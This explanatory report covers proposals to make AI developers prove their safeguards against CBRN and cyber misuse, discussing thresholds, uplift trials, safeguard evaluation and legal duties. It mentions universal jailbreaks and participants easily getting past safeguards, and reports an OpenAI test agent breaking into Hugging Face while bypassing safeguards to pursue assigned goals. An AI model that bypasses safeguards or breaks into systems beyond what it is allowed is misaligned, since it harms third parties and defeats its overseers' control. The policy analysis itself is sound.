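# Requiring AI developers to show safeguards against catastrophic misuse

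## What would developers have to show?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions and carry out tasks in nearly any field, including microbiology, chemistry and computer security. Governments, researchers and some developers worry that such a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or launch a serious cyberattack. One proposed form of regulation would require the developer of a model able to give that sort of help to show that its safeguards keep the help from people who would misuse it. The developer would have to show this before releasing the model and for as long as the model stays in use.

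Much of the idea began as company policy. By December 2025, twelve developers had published rules for handling severe risks from their own models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. No federal law in the United States requires developers to evaluate such risks before release. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, noted this in December 2026 when it published its own bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*.

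### Knowledge with two uses

The knowledge that makes a model useful to a weapon builder is mostly ordinary science. Developers train general-purpose models on huge amounts of text, including journal articles, textbooks and computer code. The models can then explain why a cell culture died or why a program crashes, and the person asking may be a vaccine researcher, a student or, very rarely, somebody planning an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that write laboratory protocols, troubleshoot procedures and supply some of the practical know-how that people usually learn only by working in a lab. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use, because the same abilities could speed up drug discovery and the diagnosis of disease. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical ability as a source of severe risk in its *Preparedness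 Framework* (2025), and the entry begins with the discoveries that the same ability makes possible.

In computer security, the information needed for defense and attack is almost entirely the same. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker classed them all as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a break-in, for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The maintainers need such findings to repair the software, but a criminal could use them to attack any unpatched machine. OpenAI gave the model only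 to a small group of vetted customers.

A developer can leave some of the dangerous material out of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an attempt with biology, on models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The researchers acknowledge that separating harmful knowledge from harmless usually leaves grey areas, and they avoided the problem by using an existing set of test questions to define their target. Their filters removed a significant amount of training data, which may have had side effects that standard tests would miss, though they expect that building better filters will be manageable. Filtering also gave no protection when someone gave the model the missing documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gathers the dual-use knowledge into a small part of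 the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could then offer the full version to trusted users and the reduced one to everybody else. Partial removal is therefore possible, but someone still has to decide which virology counts as dangerous, and trusted users still need a model that has that knowledge.

### Uplift and thresholds

Developers would have to show safeguards against only the most serious misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* limits cyber misuse to large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage an operation can do. A single clumsy phishing email would not qualify. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or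 more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

People could cause harm on that scale before AI, so a regulator needs to know what the model adds. This is usually called uplift, meaning how much more likely an attacker is to succeed, or how much sooner, with the model than with the tools available without it. As a hypothetical example, if 2 in 100 determined amateurs would finish a dangerous task using textbooks and a search engine, and 12 in 100 would finish it with a model's help, the uplift is ten percentage points.

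What developers would have to show depends heavily on what counts as "the tools available without it". OpenAI's policy, in the passages that METR quotes, compares the model with the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Google DeepMind's compares it with a baseline that has no generative AI. The FRONTIER Act disregards information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained general-purpose AI. All three keep rival AI models out of the comparison. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues define a related term, marginal risk, as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Under that definition, a developer could release a dangerous model and correctly point out that a competitor's was just as dangerous, and the next developer could cite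 both models.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Companies define their thresholds by the type of attacker and weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention. Anthropic's policy set its upper level at substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes in the version METR compared, which the company has since replaced. Whether help is "meaningful" or "substantial" is a matter of judgement that a test score can't settle by itself.

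### The requirement in four steps

An if-then commitment is a rule of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place." A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that companies could adopt such rules voluntarily and that regulators might enforce them. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about AI risk need not agree on when dangerous models will arrive. The rule requires safeguards once they do, and people who doubt they ever will can expect it to require little more than some testing.

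As regulation, the rule has four steps. The developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer installs safeguards, shows that they work, and keeps showing this after release. For example, a hypothetical company with a new model, Heron, might answer to a national regulator, the Model Safety Office, whose threshold for biology resembles OpenAI's "High".

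The ideal test would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no expertise, give half of them Heron, and count how many in each half made and released an actual weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Heron's developer uses stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical, and cheaper question-and-answer tests. Answering questions is easier than guiding somebody through building a weapon, so a low score is fair evidence that a model is below the threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is above. Testers also have to draw out the model's full abilities, because a model that looks weak may do far better with different prompts, further training or extra tools.

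Test results are often unclear. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find some. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September, after more evaluations, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and required stronger safeguards. A regulator has to decide beforehand who bears the burden of proof when results are unclear. The Model Safety Office, for example, treats a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule it out.

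Heron's developer cannot do this, so it must show that it has misuse safeguards, which are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sorts these safeguards by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Some stop the system from behaving harmfully for people who already use it, some keep dangerous people off the system, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. Heron's developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds a classifier (a separate model that scans requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful), and limits help with the most sensitive biology to laboratories it has vetted.

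To show that its safeguards work, the company first needs to make a claim that evidence could refute. The institute advises developers to turn a usage policy ("users are not allowed to...") into a requirement on the safeguards ("safeguards must prevent users from..."), and to name the attackers and the assumptions. Heron's developer claims that a science graduate without specialist training, working for three months, will not get help above the threshold from the public version. It then hires a red team, people paid to try to defeat the safeguards, so that it can find and fix the weaknesses. The worst thing they could find is a universal jailbreak, a reusable way to get past the safeguards on nearly any harmful request, because it could supply the many answers a weapon project needs and its finder could pass it on to people unable to find it themselves.

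In the earlier invented example, 2 in 100 amateurs succeed with no model, and 12 in 100 succeed with an unprotected one. If Heron's safeguards deny the model's help to nine in ten amateurs, about 3 in 100 succeed. The one extra success per hundred, compared with having no model, is the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the success rate rises back towards 12 in 100.

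There is no settled answer to how much evidence is enough. When a red team fails to break a safeguard, that shows only that those people did not break it with the time and budget they had. The AI Security Institute wants outside parties to gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. Yet there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or to compare them between companies, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI. The Office could therefore require "adequate" safeguards in its rules and still have no accepted standard for judging Heron's.

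Evidence also becomes outdated, because attackers keep learning after release while Heron stays the same. The AI Security Institute says that new software for running models as agents and newly discovered ways around safeguards can change what users get out of a model. Heron's developer therefore retests on a schedule and whenever a new method of attack becomes public, and it tells the Office what it found. The developer's own changes can also require new tests. The FRONTIER Act lists letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature as possible "substantial modifications" if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. If the company gives Heron control of laboratory equipment next spring, it tests again for dangerous ability.

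### Disclosure, adequacy and approval

People arguing about such laws often conflate three duties. One is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish or report what safeguards exist and how it tested them. If Heron's developer publishes an accurate report that a red team got past the safeguards in an afternoon, it has fully met this duty, even though the model is as easy to misuse as before. California's SB 53 relies heavily on disclosure. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer writes the framework.

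An adequacy requirement obliges the developer to have safeguards that meet a standard, regardless of what it publishes about them. That standard could be a ceiling on residual risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, which also contains a duty to publish, mitigation is instead acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two models with the same residual risk would pass or fail together under a ceiling, but when benefits count, the one expected to bring more medical progress may pass while the other fails. A duty of care is a looser version of the adequacy requirement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted one in their own draft in September 2026, along with a power to block unsafe models.

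Prior approval means that a developer may not release a model until an authority agrees. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require it for qualifying advanced models, as Tom's Guide explains in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill is in committee, and the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

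Some other arrangements resemble prior approval. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers must submit their most powerful models for government testing before marketing them, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would make taking the test, rather than getting a favourable decision, a condition of release. A power to block lets developers release a model unless the government intervenes. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of mass harm, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If an overworked agency never reviews a model, the model stays off the market under prior approval but remains on sale if the agency only has a power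 to block.

A duty to show safeguards is an adequacy requirement that the developer must prove it meets. It can work with or without prior approval. The Model Safety Office could block Heron's release until it has read the evidence, or allow the release and intervene if the evidence turns out to be weak.

### A person who means harm

Misuse, in this sense, requires a person who intends the harm. If someone orders an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself) to attack a hospital's network, that is misuse even if the agent performs every step.

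In July 2026, agent software that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as a case of advanced models bypassing safeguards while pursuing goals their developer had assigned. No malicious user was behind the break-in, so refusing dangerous customers would not have prevented it. OpenAI's remedies instead apply to its own models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it trains its frontier models without live internet access, isolates them more strictly and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

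The FRONTIER Act also separates misuse by people from harm that models cause on their own. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists help with a CBRN or cyber weapon in one clause, and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control in others. Some tools address both problems. For example, a monitor that detects an attack in progress is useful whether a person or a model started it. Evidence carries over less well, because a red team that poses as a malicious customer learns very little about what an agent will do when its instructions are innocent.

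## Why put the duty on developers?

A law against AI-assisted attacks could bind parties other than the developer, such as users, DNA suppliers, health agencies that watch for outbreaks, and network owners who decide when to install updates. Supporters of a duty on developers argue that dangerous abilities are hard to foresee and contain, that the developer knows the model best, and that neither lawsuits nor voluntary promises give it enough reason to be careful. Each claim has weaknesses, and some critics think the effort would do more good elsewhere.

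### Surprise and copying

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for putting the duty on developers. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They judged that no model then in use appeared to pose a severe threat to public safety, but thought regulators should assume the next generation could.

Their first concern was that a language model may have abilities its developer did not expect, because developers do not program its skills one by one. More data and computing power improve overall performance fairly smoothly, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes improved suddenly. Users also find further abilities after release. For instance, they discovered that a model may solve problems much better if they ask it to reason step by step. Rules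 that cover only sensitive industries would miss a dangerous ability that anyone can use through a chatbot.

Restricting a known ability is hard too. Users keep finding ways around safeguards, and the same request can be innocent or harmful depending on facts the developer can't see. Copying makes this harder. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers that February, users posted its weights (the trained parameters) on public websites within a week.

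Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether models gain skills suddenly, but the case for testing before release does not depend on sudden gains. Nobody can test a general-purpose model for every task or recall the copies once its weights are public.

The evidence on copying is less favorable to the duty. Anderljung and colleagues report that other developers commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years, even when the original model stayed on its maker's servers. If that pace holds, strict safeguards at the leading company provide only temporary protection, which is worth little unless somebody uses the time to patch software or prepare vaccines.

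### What the developer knows

A developer can test a model before anyone else has access. As long as the model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can also monitor what users ask, change the model or shut it off. The police can't do any of this. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* in War on the Rocks, Anthropic has reported five cases of people who hid which country they were in and sought Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Criminal law may well cover such people, but a prosecutor first has to learn who and where they are, and in these cases the company held the evidence. A large developer, by contrast, is easy to find and has a business to lose.

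A developer may not know in advance what its model can do, but it can find out more easily than anyone else. Without a duty to show safeguards, it may prefer not to test, because a company that never checks whether its model can help with weapons has no alarming results to explain.

The developer also sees only part of a project. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* describes projects in which one company supplies the model, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment. The developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows what the project is for, and the laboratory controls the work. This is a good reason to make the developer answer for what it can observe, such as how often its safeguards fail in tests, but a much weaker reason to hold it responsible for everything a customer later does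 in a laboratory.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Customers can refuse to buy a product if they dislike its risks, but people who would die in an engineered epidemic don't have that choice, and most would have no dealings with the developer. Economists call this an external cost, because the developer earns the revenue while strangers bear the harm. Liability law is the usual remedy, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.

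Claims against AI companies have already reached the courts. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, agreed to settle a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot contributed to a teenager's death. In September British Columbia sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to alert police to threats on its platform before the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. Both cases involve identifiable victims and a particular chatbot. But after an engineered epidemic, the victims might live in dozens of countries, and the attacker might have used several models and deleted the records. A Nuclear Threat Initiative paper asks which country's courts would decide such a case and whose insurance would pay.

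Liability also gives a developer too little reason to prevent damage that exceeds what it could pay. Suppose Heron's developer is worth $20 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that Heron's help leads to an epidemic costing $2 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth $1 billion a year to society. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year, and the safeguard saves it only $10 million. If lawsuits were its only worry, the company would reject the safeguard at any price above $10 million a year, a hundredth of what it is worth to society. The company's expected loss is even smaller if victims might fail to prove where the attacker got help.

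Insurance can narrow this gap, because insurers can charge careful companies less and refuse to cover those without tested safeguards. But insurance payouts are capped too, and insurers would have no record of past AI-assisted epidemics to base premiums on. Companies also fear losing customers or provoking a government crackdown. The calculation leaves out these fears, so the real shortfall may be much smaller than a factor of a hundred.

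A legal duty could make liability work better. Anderljung and colleagues observe that liability is much easier to impose on someone who builds a narrow, dangerous tool, because of the builder's state of mind. The developer of a general-purpose model usually intends no harm, so a claimant might have to prove carelessness. A standard for safeguards would give the court a benchmark for judging the developer's conduct.

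The strength of the external-cost argument depends on how likely such attacks are. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Lack of skill is clearly not the only thing stopping people. But people who complete a doctorate are an unusual group, so their restraint is weak evidence of how others would act if a model gave them the same skill. Experiments are needed to determine how much skill today's models pass on.

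### Promises with conditions

Companies could take on these obligations without any law, and several did so through if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer gives a detailed example, which applies to a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic CBRN weapon. The company may offer such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting that advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If it can't do both, it should not deploy or keep the model.

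Under the rule, the parties don't have to argue about when such a model will arrive, and engineers know which safeguards they will need, so they can start work early. The primer's author hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safeguards because they can't release powerful models without them.

Agreeing on how to apply the rule is harder, because the parties still have to decide which weapons count as catastrophic and what chance of success is "substantial". Tests generally measure tasks easier than building a weapon, so the primer also allows for a buffer, in which safeguards start when results suggest that the ability is near. A sceptic then has to accept safeguards before anyone has shown that the danger exists. How wide the buffer should be depends partly on how fast one expects models to improve, so people who disagree about timing are likely to disagree again when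 they interpret the test scores.

Competition also pressures developers to weaken such promises. In 2024 Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safeguards up to standard. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centres on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

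A company can reasonably object to stopping while its rivals continue, because it would fall behind and the public would still face the rivals' models. But every company can make the same argument, so none can count on the others to keep a promise that puts them at a disadvantage. A law can bind all the companies that sell in a country at once, and no company can rewrite it alone. Companies covered by the law would still face pressure from competitors outside its reach.

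### Defences outside the AI company

The main rival view is that governments should concentrate on stopping attacks at later stages or limiting the damage. The War on the Rocks article, by a researcher of AI-accelerated bioengineering and epidemics, argues that AI tools can't invent viruses from nothing and that attackers still need vital parts of the biology supply chain. On this view, defence depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses. Some developers partly agree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that no company can sufficiently mitigate such dangers alone, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. He has an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, but he may still be right.

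These defences work whether the attacker used a domestic model, a foreign one or none at all. Many are also useful without an attack. Disease surveillance and vaccine factories help in a natural epidemic, so a government can justify them to voters who think the AI danger is exaggerated.

DNA screening targets the step from having information to obtaining materials. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who is buying. But a fixed list covers only what its compilers thought to include. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that fixed lists will not suffice once novel organisms are relatively easy to design, and that efforts to extend the lists could quickly fall behind. CSIS judged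 that ability to be considerably beyond the AI systems of the time. Scientists have since shown that AI models can design entirely new viruses, although these infect only bacteria, according to the research institute RAND (2026).

Surveillance and stockpiles have a similar weakness. According to another article in War on the Rocks, adversaries can now design threats to evade surveillance built for natural pathogens and to defeat stockpiled treatments. Vaccine factories can still help, but this is a reason to prefer factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine over stockpiles of old ones.

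In computer security, the equivalent defence is faster patching. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reported that governments and companies rushed in October 2026 to repair two critical flaws in widely used technology that AI had helped to find. The British government took some websites offline as a precaution after researchers found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many sites. At the time, there were no reports of successful attacks through the PHP flaw, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Patching works best when defenders learn of a flaw first. They lose that head start if a model that can find such flaws is released to everyone at once, so even a strategy built on patching benefits from restricting the model for a while.

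Britain has started to pay for defences of this kind. In October 2026 it announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab, an independent non-profit, will first work on detecting emerging threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to a government description reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million worth of additional support in model credits, computing, access and technical help. The government also announced £60 million for an AI-powered National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

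Public spending on defences does not remove the external cost. If developers owe nothing, a developer that weakens its safeguards increases the public's bill without paying any of it.

### Which defence stops whom

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August 2026, sets out nine measures in four groups, combining safeguards on models with defences elsewhere. The strategy concerns worst-case events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths.

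| Purpose | Measures | Attackers they mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with few resources |
| Restrict materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Individuals with few resources |
| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | Both, including those who get around the restrictions |
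| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Well-funded groups and states |

A lone attacker may have no other source of expert advice and no way to make the materials, but a state can employ its own specialists, so refusing it a chatbot's help achieves little. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), lead author Steph Guerra says that model safeguards alone would not slow a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme, whereas early detection and attribution might. The essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* contains a similar argument, that controls on materials or knowledge will probably struggle to stop states and that governments should change states' incentives instead. Preparing for outbreaks can help change those incentives, because an attack is less useful if doctors would quickly contain it.

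Some people would put the defences elsewhere, and the usual reply is that developers' safeguards can be used alongside those defences. Guerra says that attackers may get around any single measure, so a defender needs several. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack and face three defences in turn, each of which stops nine in ten of those who reach it. One person gets through, compared with 100 if there were only one defence.

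That result assumes that people who beat one defence are no better than others at beating the next, which may be false. If the 100 who get past the first defence can beat each of the other two half the time, 25 get through. RAND counts among the risks of AI that it could help people bypass controls on biological materials, so someone who gets past a model's safeguards may also get help with beating the next defence.

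The layers also depend on cooperation. Owens (2026) points out in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that several of RAND's measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and that the restrictions would cover some of the biological tools and data that medical researchers use. According to the report's summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, an attacker who consults several models and buys from several suppliers leaves ambiguous signs that look worrying only when combined. Nobody can connect these signs unless developers share what they see. This supports a duty to monitor and share warnings, which is a smaller demand than proving that safeguards are adequate.

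A legislator also can't judge how much any one layer is worth from the number of layers. If Heron's safeguards turn away ten would-be attackers and DNA suppliers would have stopped nine of them anyway, the safeguards add only one to the number stopped. They are worth more while the other defences are missing or unreliable. RAND expects some of its measures to take years to build, and in the meantime a refusal from Heron may be the main obstacle for all ten.

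## How much do AI systems help would-be attackers?

Blocking a would-be attacker is useful only if the model would have helped them. If Heron helps an amateur no more than a search engine does, its safeguards burden its developer and honest customers without stopping anyone. In biology, researchers have compared people who use models with people who don't. In computer security, they mostly test the models alone, and they have published very little on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

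### From exam scores to laboratory work

Concern about biological misuse grew when AI models began to outscore specialists on a test. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed with academic partners, has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work. A question might describe how someone grew a virus and what they saw, then ask what most likely went wrong. SecureBio and its partners looked for questions that a web search would not answer. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* (April 2025). Later models have scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

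A model that can answer such questions may still be of little use to a beginner, who has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial so far of how much large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came close to measuring how much they could help without safeguards.

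Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

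So few participants finished that the comparison can't rule out a useful amount of help from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

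People with models did slightly better on single steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models also did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four tasks that followed a basic pipetting exercise. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They added this analysis after seeing how low completion rates were, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

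The outcome surprised people who follow the subject. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with AI models would complete the core tasks, and 12% of the group without. One of the trial's organisers reports that several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat (METR, 2026).

### Novices at a computer

Results differ for tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, of up to 13 hours.

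With models, the novices' accuracy rose about three and a half-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. They also beat specialists on three of the four sets that had specialists' scores, although the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

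| Trial and task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded | 6.6% succeeded |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 68.8% succeeded | 55.3% succeeded |
| Zhang and colleagues: Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% average score | 5.1% average score |
| Zhang and colleagues: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% average score | 10.4% average score |
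| Zhang and colleagues: long virology task, with the key paper supplied | 53.4% average score | 58.2% average score |

The models in this study had their usual safeguards, yet 89.6% of the participants who used the models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely reduce dangerous use. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which consists of what participants happened to write down while answering exam questions. Many such questions resemble ordinary science, and a safeguard that allows them might still block someone who asks for help with a weapon.

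Government testers have found gains of similar size on written work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Graders scored the instructions against a checklist, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that selected sets worked. It also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments.

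The institute makes a bolder claim about physical work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes it as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM." This is consistent with the Boston trial, where some novices succeeded with models and some succeeded without them. The institute has not yet published the comparison that would show how much difference the models made.

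### Why the results differ

Participants in Hong's and Zhang's trials used models of much the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the use of older models can't explain the gap between the two trials.

Physical skill explains part of it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Boston's participants had a similar experience. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show how to keep a culture sterile or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, the people with models also grew less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without them grew more convinced that they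 were missing out.

But the models also gave bad advice, including on steps that need no laboratory skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the Boston participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Before assembling DNA, each participant had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set by reading sequences on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made the manual work look like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

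That figure may overstate the novices' manual skill, since people who worked out the right combination were probably more capable than average. Even so, more than half of those who requested materials failed before their laboratory technique could matter. The AI Security Institute found the same weakness in its tests, where models could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

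How people used the models mattered too. In the Boston trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and in the cell-growing task the heaviest users did no better than the lightest. Everyone had four hours of general training in using models. Some of Zhang's participants had tested language models or written prompts professionally, yet models working alone often outscored them. Both trials may therefore understate how much help a practised user could get from the models.

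The age of the models tested is the most important limit on applying these results today. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the Boston novices and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is plausible, but it will be untested until somebody repeats the laboratory work with newer models. It also applies only to beginners. A trained biologist would ask better questions and spot more of the wrong answers, and METR notes that trials with expert teams would be substantially harder to run.

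### Cyberattacks

A model working as an agent can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself. The attacker needs no laboratory and little manual skill, so testing the model alone gives a better estimate of the real danger than it does in biology.

The AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In early 2024, models completed apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience, about one time in ten. By late 2025 they did so half the time, and one model had become the first in the institute's tests to complete tasks that usually require a professional with more than ten years of experience. The institute estimated that the length of the tasks models could finish unaided was doubling every eight months or faster. In its May 2026 results, newer models were ahead of that trend.

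Attacking a real organisation means carrying out many such tasks in sequence, so the institute built a simulated company network that a model can take over only by completing 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

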